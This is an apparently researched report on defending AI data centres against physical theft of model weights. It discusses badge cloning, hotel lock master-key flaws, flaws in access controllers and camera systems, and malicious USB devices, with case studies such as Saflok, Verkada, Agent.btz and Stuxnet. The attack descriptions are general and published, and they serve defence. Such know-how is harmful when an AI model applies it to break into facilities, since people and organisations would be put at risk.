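Data centres are especially exposed while builders are still working on them. At ISC West, an American security trade show, a panel discussed sites that are half in operation and half under construction. SecurityInfoWatch's *Data Center Hyper Growth Is Outpacing Security Execution, ISC West Panel Says* (2026) quotes Glenn Lemke of the installation company Pavion, who compared some of them to small cities with 5,000 to 7,000 workers. Many of the workers travel in from other parts of the country. Lemke was talking mainly about workplace safety, but the numbers also matter for security because nobody can recognise that many people by sight.

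With so many people on site, it is less safe to assume that everyone with a valid badge still needs access. Lemke said that badges sometimes stay in the system after their holders have finished work. If a site with 6,000 badges fails to cancel 1 per cent of them, 60 people who no longer work there can still open doors. Setting badges to expire at the end of a contract unless a manager renews them is more reliable than expecting a busy manager to remember to cancel them. The site can also check its active badges against each contractor's current staff list every day.

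Construction can also put thousands of people inside the outer fence. In the invented data centre with three sensors, a construction worker who starts inside the fence never triggers the fence sensor. With the stronger cage, an alarm at the building door still gives responders enough time, so the probability of interruption falls only from 0.9 to 0.8. With the original cage, that alarm comes too late, and the probability falls from 0.5 to zero. A live hall beside a construction site therefore needs its own fence or wall and its own entrance, with detection at that boundary as well as at the edge of the property.

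Faults introduced during construction can remain after the site opens. Lemke warned that a technician or subcontractor who makes a mistake once may repeat it 60 or 70 times. If the mistake is in how door sensors are wired, several layers of security can fail together. Someone other than the installer should test every door before the operator accepts it. The operator also needs to search a finished hall before the first sensitive machine arrives, because builders have had access to the walls, ceilings and cable routes.

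The Security Industry Association, whose data centre board sponsored the panel, wants security staff involved before a company buys land or signs a lease, which would let them plan a separate workers' entrance before construction starts. The panellists mostly represented companies that sell security equipment or installation. The published account of the panel is reasonable evidence of conditions on these sites, but it includes no count of intrusions, so it doesn't show how often attackers exploit those conditions.

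### Discarded drives and staff devices

Physical access control protects data only while the data stay on site. When a drive is thrown away, or leaves in a server returned for repair, its data leave with it, and whoever obtains the drive may never need to visit the site. This poses little risk to the attacker, yet neither of RAND's two examples of direct physical access involves discarded equipment.

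Destroying storage media on site restores the protection, provided staff know which equipment contains storage. A server sent back because of a faulty accelerator may hold a drive with a model checkpoint on it. Staff should match each drive's serial number against the record of its destruction, with a second person watching, so that one employee can't keep a drive and report it destroyed. Encryption adds a second layer of protection if the keys never leave with the drive.

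Phones and laptops leave the site every day, and RAND expects attackers to target them when the premises are well secured. A laptop that can log in to the developer's systems may be as useful to an attacker as a visit to the building, and it is easier to reach in an employee's home, which has no guards or single-person portal. RAND adds that a capable attacker can anonymously hire local criminals to break in, at almost no risk to itself. Other attackers may enter the home as invited guests or tradespeople.

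Travel gives states an even better opportunity. They can inspect devices at airports under the guise of a security check, or reach them in hotel rooms while the owner is out. A traveller can't easily turn to the police when an official takes the device. RAND cites news reports that the contents of the laptop of Carlos Gutierrez, then US commerce secretary, were believed to have been copied during a trip to China in 2007. It also cites the case of Sidd Bikkannavar, an employee at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, whom American border officers detained on his return from Chile and pressured into letting them search his work phone. The copying of Gutierrez's laptop is only suspected, and Bikkannavar's case shows only that border officers can get into a work device.

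Drive encryption protects the data on a stolen laptop from an ordinary thief. It is weaker against someone who has secretly filmed the owner typing the password or who can copy the memory of a running machine. RAND warns that even some switched-off devices are vulnerable. A developer can limit the damage by keeping weights off portable devices and allowing staff to export them only from controlled machines inside the site. Employees who travel can take a spare laptop that has no access to sensitive systems. If a device has been out of its owner's control, the security team should replace it and cancel its logins. The team should not punish the employee for reporting it, because that may discourage others from coming forward.

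Strict entry rules can also increase the number of exposed laptops. An engineer who spends half an hour getting into the data hall for every small repair will ask to do the work remotely, and each laptop allowed remote access is another device that an attacker can look for in a house or hotel room.

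## Weaknesses in electronic locks, badges and cameras

An attacker who can't persuade anyone to open a door may be able to defeat the equipment that controls it. RAND considers these attacks much like other hacking. A flaw in the badge, reader, controller, lock or management server can let an attacker open the door.

A forged badge raises no alarm at the door. In the hypothetical data centre with the stronger cage, the probability of interruption was 0.9. If an intruder's forged badge works at both doors, only the fence sensor can still detect him, so the probability falls to 0.5 at best. If the badge also opens the gate in the fence, the probability falls to zero.

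### Badges that only state a number

The simplest electronic badges send the same number to every reader. Stockenreitner and Schober, researchers at the security company SEC Consult, write in *Hands-Free Lockpicking* (2026) that in many cases the reader captures only this number, which the system then checks. Anyone who picks up the number can copy it to another badge and use that badge in place of the original. The original never goes missing, so its holder has nothing to report. Encrypting the number doesn't help if the encrypted version is also the same every time, because an attacker can copy that instead.

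Challenge and response removes this weakness. The badge's chip holds a secret key, and the reader or controller sends it a fresh random number, the challenge. The chip calculates a response from the challenge and the key, and the device at the door checks the response. The key never leaves the chip, so an eavesdropper learns only the response to one challenge. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit challenges, so the same one will practically never come up again. The challenges must be random, though. If a badly designed reader could produce only 1,000 different ones, a recorded response would work about once in 1,000 attempts.

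In many systems, the device at the door checks the badge's response using a copy of the badge's secret key, or a master key from which it can work out any badge's key. An attacker who extracts that key from one device may be able to imitate every badge on the site. Certificate-based cards avoid this by using two linked keys. The private key stays in the card and produces the response, while the public key can check a response but can't produce one. A certificate, a statement digitally signed by an authority the site trusts, ties the public key to its holder. The authority's signing key needs very good protection, because a thief could use it to issue valid certificates to anyone. The site also has to keep checking which certificates the authority has cancelled.

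Even the most secure card works for someone who steals it. An attacker might also relay messages between the reader and a card in an employee's pocket elsewhere, so a correct response doesn't prove that the card is at the door. Some systems counter this by rejecting responses that take too long. Sites that are replacing old badges with new ones often let readers accept both for a while, and until they stop, an attacker can get in by copying an old badge.

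Exit readers add a cheap check. If a badge is already logged as inside, the system can refuse it at the entrance and alert a guard. This catches a copied badge used while the real holder is at work, but not one used at night after the holder has left.

### What hotel locks show about secret designs

The best-known research on electronic locks concerns hotels, so it provides evidence about the technology but not about data centres. A typical hotel lock has no permanent connection to a central computer, so it relies on the data on the card. Hotels also give cards to thousands of strangers and don't post guards in the corridors. A data centre's controllers can check each badge against a current list, so a forged badge has to match someone who has permission to enter. Still, manufacturers such as dormakaba sell to both hotels and large companies, and some of the mistakes in hotel locks could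 occur in any electronic lock.

In July 2012 software developer Cody Brocious presented flaws in Onity's locks. Security Magazine's *Hacker Will Expose Potential Flaw in Four Million Hotel Room Locks* (2012) gives the company's figure of four to five million hotel rooms, while Network Computing's *Hotel Keycard Lock Hacker Questions Firmware Fix* gives four to ten million locks. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the locks did not encrypt their communications or protect their memory from being read. Brocious's method worked only sometimes, and Onity called it unreliable and complex.

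Burglars apparently found the attack reliable enough to use. Hospitality Technology's *Locking Hack Draws Fire for Both Hotel and Vendor* describes break-ins at a Hyatt hotel in Houston that September, and the company managing the hotel believed the thieves had used this flaw. ACLU's *Hotel Lock Security Vulnerability is Reminder of Government's Ambiguous Role* mentions a string of thefts in Texas, all from rooms with vulnerable locks. Brocious had presented the flaws before Onity had a repair ready, and the thefts are a strong argument for telling the manufacturer first and giving it time to prepare one.

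F-Secure's *Researchers Find Way to Create Master Keys to Hotels* says that researchers at the Finnish security company found a flaw in Vision, a lock system made by Assa Abloy. From any card issued in a building, even one that had expired years earlier, they could derive a master key for the whole building. They became curious after someone stole a colleague's laptop from a locked hotel room. The hotel dismissed the complaint because there was no sign of forced entry and nothing in the lock software's logs. The research took more than a decade of part-time work. F-Secure told Assa Abloy about the flaw in April 2017, and PhocusWire reports that Assa Abloy provided a patch in February 2018.

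F-Secure and Assa Abloy described the scale of the problem differently. F-Secure spoke of millions of locks, and Fortune (2018) reported 40,000 locations in 166 countries. Assa Abloy said only a small portion of its clients used Vision, covering about 3 to 6 per cent of all hotel rooms. F-Secure sells security services and Assa Abloy sells locks, so neither is a neutral source.

Vision used encryption, but TechNewsWorld quotes Timo Hirvonen, one of the researchers, as calling encryption "not a silver bullet". It made the system harder to start analysing, but a lock that reads encrypted cards has to contain whatever it needs to decrypt them, and an attacker can buy a lock and study it for as long as he likes.

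*Unsaflok* (Wouters, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar failure in dormakaba's Saflok system, which affected more than three million locks at over 13,000 properties in 131 countries. An attacker with one card from a property, current or expired, could forge a pair of cards that opened every door there. The entry for *CVE-2024-29916* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) attributes this partly to how the system calculated the keys protecting each card's data. The formula used only the card's identifying number and no secret, so anyone who knew the formula could calculate the keys. According to *Unsaflok*, several people had worked it out over the years.

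Knowing the formula was enough to copy a card, but forging one for any door also required a weakness in a second encryption algorithm protecting the card data, according to dormakaba's *Saflok systems (System 6000™, Ambiance™, and Community™)*. Holland's 2025 conference talk, *Hacking Hotel Locks; The Saflok Vulnerabilities Expanded*, uses the system as an example of why security products should not rely on a secret design. A sound design stays secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the keys. Data centre operators can apply this principle by choosing systems with published algorithms that independent experts have tried to break.

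These flaws can also make the access log misleading. According to F-Secure, a Vision master key could open a lock without leaving a record, and Wouters and colleagues warn that Saflok logs could attribute an entry to the wrong card or employee. An operator who relied on the log alone to investigate a missing drive might accuse an innocent technician. Neither team knew of anyone using its method in a real attack, but this is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, since one might leave no trace or point to somebody else.

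### The connection between reader and controller

A badge reader has to be on the unprotected side of the door, where an attacker may be able to reach it and the wire behind it. In many older systems, the reader sends the badge's number along that wire with nothing to prove where it came from, so the controller can't distinguish the reader from another device sending the same signal. Someone with access to the wire could also record the badge numbers of everyone who enters.

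An expensive card can lose its benefit if the reader verifies it by challenge and response but then sends an unencrypted number to the controller, because an attacker can ignore the card and imitate the reader. The remedy is to encrypt the connection and have the reader and controller authenticate each other. The Open Supervised Device Protocol, a standard maintained by the Security Industry Association, supports this, but the encryption is optional, so the operator has to confirm that the installer switched it on and replaced any default keys.

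Another design stores no secrets in the reader, so an attacker who pulls it off the wall doesn't obtain the site's keys. In one dormakaba system that Stockenreitner and Schober examined, the reader can work purely as an antenna, relaying the card's messages to the controller, which does all the checking. An alarm that sounds when anyone removes a reader is useful with either design.

Adding a fingerprint reader can make a door less secure. Stockenreitner and Schober saw several companies install one beside the card reader to strengthen the check. Such readers often connect directly to the internal network, so the companies had put a network connection in an area open to visitors. They say this applies to almost all manufacturers. Operators can prevent this exposure by connecting the outside reader only to equipment behind the door and blocking every message from it except the few it needs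 to send.

### Controllers and management servers

A forged badge opens only the doors its real holder may use, but an attacker who controls the management server can open any door, add himself to the permission database or delete the record of his visit. The server and the controllers are ordinary computers with ordinary software flaws, and they get less scrutiny than most computers. Stockenreitner and Schober explain that independent researchers rarely test such systems because they are expensive, complicated to set up and usually unavailable to private buyers.

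SEC Consult chose dormakaba's exos system for its Vienna office in 2017. When the company moved again in 2023, it was left with a complete set of equipment it no longer needed. The two researchers rebuilt it as a test system and tried to open doors without permission. They soon succeeded, and eventually reported more than 20 flaws.

Some flaws in electronic access systems are elementary. SecurityWeek's *Access System Flaws Enabled Hackers to Unlock Doors at Major European Firms* lists passwords written permanently into the software and functions that did not require a login. Attackers could use the flaws to unlock doors directly and obtain people's PINs. Dormakaba, the manufacturer, said that a few thousand customers were potentially affected, a small number of them with high security requirements. They include energy providers and airport operators, which makes this case more relevant to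 data centres than cases involving hotels.

Dormakaba also said that an attacker would first need access to the customer's network or hardware, and that it knew of no real attacks. Stockenreitner and Schober agree that an attacker needs this access but think it is easier to get than it sounds. They found a few dozen of the controllers reachable from the internet, probably because of configuration mistakes or forgotten test systems. They had also seen controllers mounted in public areas, against the manufacturer's instructions.

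In almost all the installations they had seen, controllers for different zones shared a network without adequate separation. A weakness in the lobby's controller could then expose the one guarding the most sensitive room. An attacker on that network could use the same flaw to open both the building door and the data-hall door, which breaks the assumption in Sandia's calculation that layers fail independently.

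Government advisories describe similar problems in other widely used systems. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned in *Johnson Controls iSTAR Ultra, iSTAR Ultra SE, iSTAR Ultra G2* (August 2025) that attackers could modify the software of certain door controllers and enter the space they protect. One flaw let anyone who could already log in to a controller's web application take complete control of the device. Johnson Controls had fixed that flaw in a 2024 update, so customers who installed updates promptly were already protected from it. CISA had no reports of attacks that used the flaws.

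In July 2026, CISA (2026) announced an advisory on the same manufacturer's C-CURE 9000, which Trout's *The Access-Control System That Needs Access Control* describes as software for running building access control and video. According to CISA's summary, reproduced in viry.cz's *CVE-2026-21655*, an attacker with network access could run their own code on the system. *CVE-2026-21655* (2026), from Croatia's computer emergency team, CERT.hr, lists versions before 3.2 as affected. Because the flaw is in the software that controls which doors each card can open, the attacker would not need a badge, and certificate-based cards would not prevent the attack.

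For the 2025 flaws, CISA recommended keeping such systems off the internet and separating their network from the business network with firewalls. A network used only for security equipment makes it much harder for an attacker to open doors with a stolen office login. Complete isolation is difficult to maintain, however, because the permission database must be updated when people join or leave the company, and the maintenance contractor will probably want remote access. The bank in the Sumitomo Mitsui case had good reason to link its doors to its computer logins, but such a link connects two networks that an operator would otherwise keep separate. A connection that only sends badge records out of the security network keeps most of the benefit with less risk.

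Isolation also makes patching slower, because someone has to carry each update to the system by hand. Operators may then postpone updates because they assume nobody can reach the system. Postponing them is risky if a forgotten cable or misconfigured firewall has already connected the system to other networks in the building.

### Cameras reachable from the network

Staff use cameras to check whether an alarm is real, so an attacker who controls the cameras can lead them to dismiss a real intrusion as a false alarm. RAND notes that someone with access to a camera system could find its blind spots or disable it during a break-in.

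In March 2021 a hacker gained access to internet-connected cameras sold by Verkada, an American company. According to the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, the hacker had access to more than 150,000 live cameras, including some in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verkada Facing Penalty After Hackers Viewed Sensitive Video Footage* reports that Verkada said there was no evidence of access beyond some of the cameras belonging to 97 customers. Both accounts can be true, because the FTC's figure counts the cameras that the hacker could have watched, and the other customers remained exposed until Verkada shut the hacker out.

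The breach resulted from a mistake at the supplier and didn't require one by any customer. Duo quotes the government's complaint, which blamed Verkada for failing to take proper precautions during a scheduled server update. This left a weakness in a customer-support server, which the hacker used to gain the highest level of privileges. The complaint also alleged that an outside consultant had already warned the company of security gaps that it did not address.

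The FTC says the customer data Verkada held included floorplans, which would help a burglar even without video. The settlement required an information security programme with outside audits. Verkada also had to pay $2.95 million, but that penalty was for its marketing emails, so it is a poor guide to what lax camera security costs a supplier.

A site can avoid this dependence on a supplier by storing its video locally and keeping the cameras on the isolated security network. The operator then has to maintain the system itself, and a neglected local server may be worse than a well-run supplier's service. In either case, the system should raise an alarm when a camera stops sending video. That won't catch an attacker who supplies a false or frozen picture, so staff should sometimes compare the screen with what a patrolling guard sees at the same moment.

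### Why old equipment stays in use

Wouters and colleagues reported the Saflok flaws in September 2022. Dormakaba began upgrading hotels 14 months later, and by March 2024 it had updated or replaced about 36 per cent of the affected locks, which left more than 1.9 million. At that rate, the work would have taken about seven more months. Schneier (2024), in *Security Vulnerability in Saflok's RFID-Based Keycard Locks*, quotes a report that some older installations might take years, and guesses that for many locks the weakness will be permanent.

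The delay is partly physical, because the locks have no internet connection and a technician has to visit every door. Each hotel also needs new cards and upgraded front-desk software, and may have to change the lifts and car parks that read the same cards. Nobody can tell by looking at a lock whether it has been upgraded. The work has also continued after the first upgrade, with dormakaba listing further Saflok and card advisories from May 2025, August 2025 and January 2026.

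Replacing locks can also lead to disputes over who pays. RAND says that the Onity repair needed new hardware in every affected lock, and that the company refused for months to pay for the circuit boards. SiliconANGLE's *Onity Announces "Fix" For Vulnerable Hotel Key Card Locks* (2012) reports that Onity offered a free repair in November 2012 but would not reveal what it consisted of, so hotels had to trust that it worked. RAND warned in 2024 that many of the locks might still be vulnerable.

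Dormakaba began selling Saflok locks in 1988, and Vision had been in use for 20 years when F-Secure published its findings. Owners keep equipment like this for decades because it still works long after its security has become obsolete. Replacing one part may also mean replacing others, since a new kind of badge may need new readers, which may need new wiring and controllers. In a working data centre, somebody also has to guard each door while technicians take it apart. A company might replace its accelerators several times before it replaces the readers outside the hall.

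New hardware can still run old software. Stockenreitner and Schober found that dormakaba's newer controllers ran almost all the components of the previous generation, including a web server that its author had released as a demonstration more than 18 years earlier. They advise customers to replace the oldest controllers as soon as possible. heise's *Access control systems* reports that SEC Consult first contacted dormakaba in April 2024, while dormakaba's *Security Advisories* are dated 26 January 2026. The manufacturer told heise that it had fixed the flaws gradually through its standard releases, with field tests at selected customers. This caution is understandable because a faulty update could lock staff out or leave doors open. However, the process took 21 months, and some fixes still require manual work at each site.

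Many AI data centres are new, so their owners can buy certificate-based cards and encrypted wiring from the start. A developer that rents space in an older building takes over whatever the landlord installed. It can fit a separate system to its own cage, with its own badges and server, so that a flaw in the landlord's equipment does not open the cage as well as the building. The purchase contract should state how long the manufacturer will supply security updates and who pays if a flaw requires new hardware.

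### Second factors and guards

A second factor protects a door when someone has copied or stolen a badge. An intruder who gets three attempts at a random four-digit PIN has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. The chance is higher if people choose their own PINs or if the intruder can watch them typing. A fingerprint or iris is harder for someone else to use, but it can't be changed if the stored record leaks.

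Both kinds of factor usually depend on the same server as the badge. The exos flaws exposed PINs as well as doors, and an attacker who can command a lock to open doesn't need a credential. A second factor therefore helps a lot against a copied badge but may not help against a compromised server.

A guard can provide a check that doesn't rely on that server by comparing the face of each person who badges in with a photograph taken at enrolment, and confirming that the person has a reason to be there that day. The photograph has to come from a separately protected record, because an attacker who can edit the permission database could otherwise add his own picture to it. In the forged-badge example, if a guard at the building door recognises and immediately stops seven in ten such intruders, the probability of interruption rises from 0.5 to 0.85.

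The seven-in-ten figure is an assumption, and a tired guard at a busy entrance could do much worse. People are often poor at matching a stranger's face to a photograph, and guards will get used to overlooking differences when employees change their appearance after enrolment, for example by growing a beard. The check works best at the entrance to the data hall, where fewer people pass and the guard may know most of them. There should also be a rule for when the system fails, giving the guard a printed list and the authority to make people wait, even if forty technicians are due to start their shift.

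## Malicious portable devices

A malicious portable device is a small piece of hardware, such as a USB stick or cable, built or altered to attack any computer it plugs into. An authorised person can carry one past the fence, doors and cage while the attacker is in another country. A guard can check that a technician matches the photograph on file, but is unlikely to ask about the memory stick on the technician's key ring.

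### Why a computer accepts the device

When somebody plugs in a USB device, it sends the computer a description of itself, including its type, maker and model. The computer normally acts on that description without checking it, so a new keyboard works within seconds, but a malicious device can also pass for a harmless one. Badges that only send a number have the same weakness. A device with a secret key could prove its identity by challenge and response, as better badges do, but ordinary keyboards and memory sticks can't.

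Malicious devices differ in what they exploit:

- Storage carrying malware: the device really is a memory stick or disk. It exploits flaws in the software that reads it, or the willingness of its user to open a file.
- A device posing as a keyboard: it may look like a memory stick, but it describes itself to the computer as a keyboard and sends keystrokes. The computer treats them as if the logged-in employee had typed them.
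- A cable or peripheral with a hidden radio: it does its ordinary job, so nobody has a reason to replace it, but it also gives an isolated machine a link to someone outside.
- A rogue network device: it plugs into a network socket and exploits networks that accept any equipment connected inside the building.

Nobody can reliably tell a malicious portable device from a harmless one by looking. *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find* (Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues) cites a 2014 demonstration in which researchers reprogrammed a USB drive to act as a keyboard, or as a network connection that intercepted traffic. Scanning the files on such a drive doesn't detect the attack, because it isn't stored in them.

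A small radio is a slow way to steal model weights, since sending one terabyte at 10 megabits per second takes more than nine days. It can send a password in a fraction of a second, so a hidden radio is more useful for getting into a system than for copying large amounts of data from it. Unless the device can use a mobile phone network, the attacker also needs a receiver within range, which is harder to arrange when a large campus keeps strangers far from the building.

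How a malicious device gets in determines which checks could catch it. Staff who find a USB stick and plug it in have valid badges and mean no harm, so vetting won't stop them. An insider who deliberately carries one in knows which machine to target and may need only seconds beside it. A device that comes with purchased equipment arrives through the loading dock with proper paperwork, and the site's own technicians install it.

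### The dropped-drive experiment

Security consultants had long claimed that people would plug in any USB stick they found. Tischer and colleagues tested this at the University of Illinois in the last week of April 2015. Eight students dropped 297 sticks at 30 places on the campus, including car parks, corridors and classrooms. Some sticks had no label. Others had keys attached, a return address, or a label reading "confidential" or "final exam solutions". The files were named like ordinary documents and photos but were web pages. Opening one on a computer with an internet connection loaded a picture from the researchers' server, so the researchers could identify the stick without running any code on the finder's machine.

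People took 290 of the sticks (98 per cent) and opened at least one file on 135 of them (45 per cent). The first stick was plugged into a computer within six minutes, and the median time was 6.9 hours. Tischer and colleagues put the success rate at between 45 and 98 per cent, because someone could plug in a stick without opening a file. Their data suggest a maximum of 86 per cent, because finders returned 36 sticks that had never been plugged in (out of 54 returned), leaving at most 254 that could have been.

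Most finders seem to have wanted to help. Of the 62 who gave valid answers to a survey, 68 per cent said they meant to return the stick and 18 per cent said they were curious. People tend to give the more flattering reason, but what finders did with sticks that had a return address also suggests they wanted to help. They opened files on 29 per cent of those, compared with 45 per cent of the unlabelled ones, perhaps because they had another way to reach the owner, though a difference this size could also be chance. Labels meant to tempt people made no significant difference. Curiosity still played a part, as on the sticks that held both a résumé and holiday photos, 14 finders opened the résumé first and 13 opened a photo.

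Two thirds of those surveyed took no precautions. A few protected themselves by putting the university at risk, including one who wrote, "I sacrificed a university computer." A data centre employee who reasoned this way would plug the stick into a work machine, which is what an attacker wants.

A campus full of students differs from a data centre, and only seven of the survey respondents were staff. In a separate study for the trade association CompTIA, researchers dropped 200 drives in public places in four cities, and finders opened only 17 per cent. Even that rate would be a problem for a site that relied on its employees' caution. If employees found ten drives, each with an independent 17 per cent chance of being opened, there would be an 84 per cent chance of their opening at least one.

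Opening a file doesn't necessarily infect the computer. By the time of the experiment, Windows no longer ran programs automatically from a USB drive, so malware on one needed either an unpatched flaw or a user to start it, whereas a device imitating a keyboard needs neither. The experiment is more than ten years old, and people may have become warier or use memory sticks less. It is good evidence that ordinary people did this readily in 2015, but it doesn't give a rate that a data centre could use today.

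Most of the people who handed in the sticks ran a department's lost-property desk or worked in IT. This suggests that a site could cheaply reduce the risk by giving staff an obvious place to leave anything they find and having the security team examine it on a computer that isn't connected to anything else.

### Spying tools that cross air gaps

A system protected by an air gap has no network connection to the outside world, so staff often use portable storage to bring updates in and take results out. The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared every publicly known set of malware built to cross air gaps. It counted 17 over 15 years, four of which came to light in the first half of 2020. All 17 attacked Windows and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. Their purpose was espionage, though at least one could also sabotage equipment.

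Most of these tools needed no operator or collaborator on site. The attacker first infected an ordinary internet-connected computer, often by email. The malware then copied itself to any USB drive plugged into that computer, and reached the isolated network when someone used the drive there. Stolen files could return the same way. The drive was typically an employee's own rather than one the attacker had planted. ESET found fewer tools that seemed to need such a person on site.

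About half of the 17 tools could only send information out. The rest could also receive commands, but most of those understood only a few. All 17 needed a drive to travel back from the isolated network before the attacker received anything. A site that never lets drives back out would therefore have blocked this channel for stolen data, although that rule wouldn't prevent sabotage.

More than three quarters of the tools used malicious shortcut files or the Windows feature that starts programs automatically from a drive. Over ten years, Microsoft patched more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcuts. Prompt updates would have helped a great deal, but isolated computers, like isolated door controllers, tend to get updates late.

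Academic researchers have demonstrated many ways to get data across an air gap using physical signals instead of a drive. ESET found no confirmed case of an attacker using one, and advises sites to deal with USB drives first. The advice is sensible, but ESET's review can't show how common hidden radios and false keyboards are, because it counts only malware that somebody has caught or that has appeared in leaked documents. A radio inside a cable may leave no malware on the computer. Isolated machines also don't send security companies the reports they usually use to discover new threats, and several of the 17 tools ran for years before anyone exposed them.

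All 17 attacked Windows, which reflects past targets more than technical limits. AI servers mostly run Linux, and Tischer and colleagues cite research showing that similar attacks work on Linux too. An attacker might still prefer to target an administrator's Windows laptop, which can control thousands of servers.

### Agent.btz and the stick in the car park

In October 2008, analysts at the US National Security Agency found Agent.btz, a worm (malware that copies itself between computers), on classified American military networks. In the best-known account, a foreign intelligence agency left an infected USB stick in the car park of an American base in the Middle East, and someone picked it up and plugged it in. We Are The Mighty's *The worst cyber attack in DoD history came from a USB drive* presents the car park as fact in its headline. Securelist's *Agent.btz*, published by the Russian security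 company Kaspersky, repeats the story but says Kaspersky doesn't know whether it is accurate and has heard several others.

William Lynn, then the US deputy defence secretary, wrote in 2010 that someone had inserted an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, reported by CHDS, an American centre for homeland security, he said someone had used a thumb drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. This official account doesn't mention a car park, and it sounds more like an employee breaking a rule to get some work done than someone plugging in a drive they had found.

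*Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) draws on interviews with two dozen current and former officials and others who knew about the operation. In the scenario it gives as likely, an American in Afghanistan used a drive on an infected computer in an internet café and then on a classified machine. One former official was fairly confident that it had begun with "somebody going to a kiosk". Business Insider's *The Russians reportedly once used an ingenious tactic to break into US* gives another version, taken from a book by Fred Kaplan, in which Russians planted infected drives in kiosks near NATO's headquarters in Kabul and waited for a soldier to buy one.

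Investigators collected thousands of drives but never identified the first infected one, so nobody can rule out the car park explanation. The café explanation is more plausible, because an ordinary drive could have picked up the worm by accident. The worm had circulated on the internet for months and had reached the military computers of a NATO government by June 2008. According to Securelist, Kaspersky's software detected it on the computers of more than 63,000 users in 147 countries in 2011.

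People also disagreed about whether anyone had aimed the worm at the military. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, quotes officers who had worked on the clean-up and doubted that a hostile government was behind it. The worm was a variant of one that a security company had rated a very low risk. Lynn insisted that it was tied to a foreign intelligence service but wouldn't give the evidence. Nakashima found some former officials who were sure the Defense Department was the target and others who suspected Russian criminals.

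Officials said there was no evidence that the worm had delivered any secrets, but the Pentagon still took nearly 14 months to remove it. Shachtman reports that General Kevin Chilton, who led US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and couldn't get an answer in over a month. An organisation is unlikely to notice an extra device if it can't list the computers it already has.

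If the café version is right, the drive probably belonged to the person who used it, so teaching staff not to pick up stray sticks would not have prevented the infection. A rule against using the same drive on both networks would have addressed the cause, provided people had another way to move their files.

### Who carried Stuxnet into Natanz

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged hundreds of uranium enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Zetter and Modderkolk reported in *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (2019) that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had recruited an Iranian engineer, who got into the plant by posing as a mechanic from a front company. According to SC Media's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel plant Stuxnet*, he either used a USB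 stick on the plant's systems himself or infected the system of an engineer who worked there. This account matches RAND's example of a mechanic who carried malware into Natanz.

In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant identified the recruit differently, as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who lived in Dubai, did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) says the newspaper investigated for two years and spoke to dozens of people, including 19 from the Dutch security services. Huib Modderkolk worked on both investigations, so the new version is a correction by one of the original reporters.

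SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian* also reports a different device: one of the newspaper's sources said the malware was on a water pump that van Sabben installed at the plant. The Dutch trade publication Computable reported that Stuxnet most likely did not arrive on a USB stick. Ralph Langner, who had analysed the malware in depth, objected that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". He is surely right about the pump itself, although a control unit or laptop that came with it could hold software. Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA at the time, couldn't confirm that a pump was used because the matter was still classified.

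The stick and the pump may both have played a part. In IO+'s *Operation Stuxnet*, a researcher explains that Stuxnet had at least two variants and that the first needed physical access to the complex. He left open whether that variant came in on a stick or in a pump.

There is therefore better evidence that a recruited insider delivered the malware than there is for any particular device, but even the insider's role rests largely on intelligence sources whose accounts outsiders can't check. The secondary reports also contradict one another on simpler facts, such as when van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident. DutchNews.nl dates the accident to two years after the 2007 operation, while SecurityWeek puts it two weeks after the attack.

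How much he knew is also uncertain. Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024) says that neither he nor the AIVD knew the specifics of the operation. If so, he could have answered a guard's questions about the malware truthfully and still brought it in. To stop him, the plant would have had to examine the equipment or refuse to let an outside supplier connect it.

### What each defence misses

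The defences below cover different devices, so a site that adopts only one remains vulnerable to the devices it doesn't cover. This assessment is based on how the devices work, since none of these cases involved a controlled comparison of defences.

A controlled transfer station is a separate computer that scans any files staff need to bring into the protected network. Staff then copy the approved files to a drive that stays inside. This helps defend against the tools in ESET's review, because a drive from outside never touches a protected machine. The scanner can miss new malware, so the site should accept only the file types it needs and regularly restore the station to a clean state. ESET, which sells security software, adds that such software on the protected machines can block several classes of attack if staff keep it up to date. A transfer station does not protect against a cable with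 a radio, a rogue network device or a device posing as a keyboard that someone plugs straight into a server.

A device allowlist lists the devices that a computer will accept. It can allow a single model of drive, or only drives with particular serial numbers, which is enough to block most USB sticks that people find. But many sites restrict only storage, so a device posing as a keyboard gets through. Adding keyboards to the list helps, but a device that copies the description of an approved keyboard still gets in, because the computer identifies devices only by that description. The list also admits an approved drive that has picked up malware. The computer may not detect a device that sits between it and a keyboard and only records what passes, and the list doesn't cover network sockets.

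Removing or filling USB ports is more secure than disabling them in software, because an attacker who has gained control of a computer can reverse a software setting but can't remotely restore a physically closed port. Servers in a data hall rarely need a keyboard because administrators manage most of them over the network, but a workstation that needs one must keep at least one port. Closed ports keep out USB sticks, false keyboards and altered USB cables, but not rogue network devices or anything hidden inside equipment that the site installs.

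The operator can switch off unused network sockets and require each machine to prove its identity with a certificate before the network accepts it. These measures stop someone from plugging a rogue device into a wall socket, but they are less effective against a device placed between the network and a machine it has already accepted. They have no effect on USB devices, or on a radio that bypasses the site's network.

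Bans and searches are meant to keep devices out of the room. After the discovery of Agent.btz, the US Defense Department banned thumb drives worldwide, and IEEE Spectrum's *DoD Confirms Flash Drive Breached its IT Security in 2008* describes a suspension that also covered cameras, hand-held computers and printers. Officers in the field objected because they used the drives to download combat imagery and share reports. The ban lasted from November 2008 to February 2010, when officials lifted part of it. A site is more likely to keep a ban in place if it sets up a transfer station first, so that staff can do their jobs without breaking the ban.

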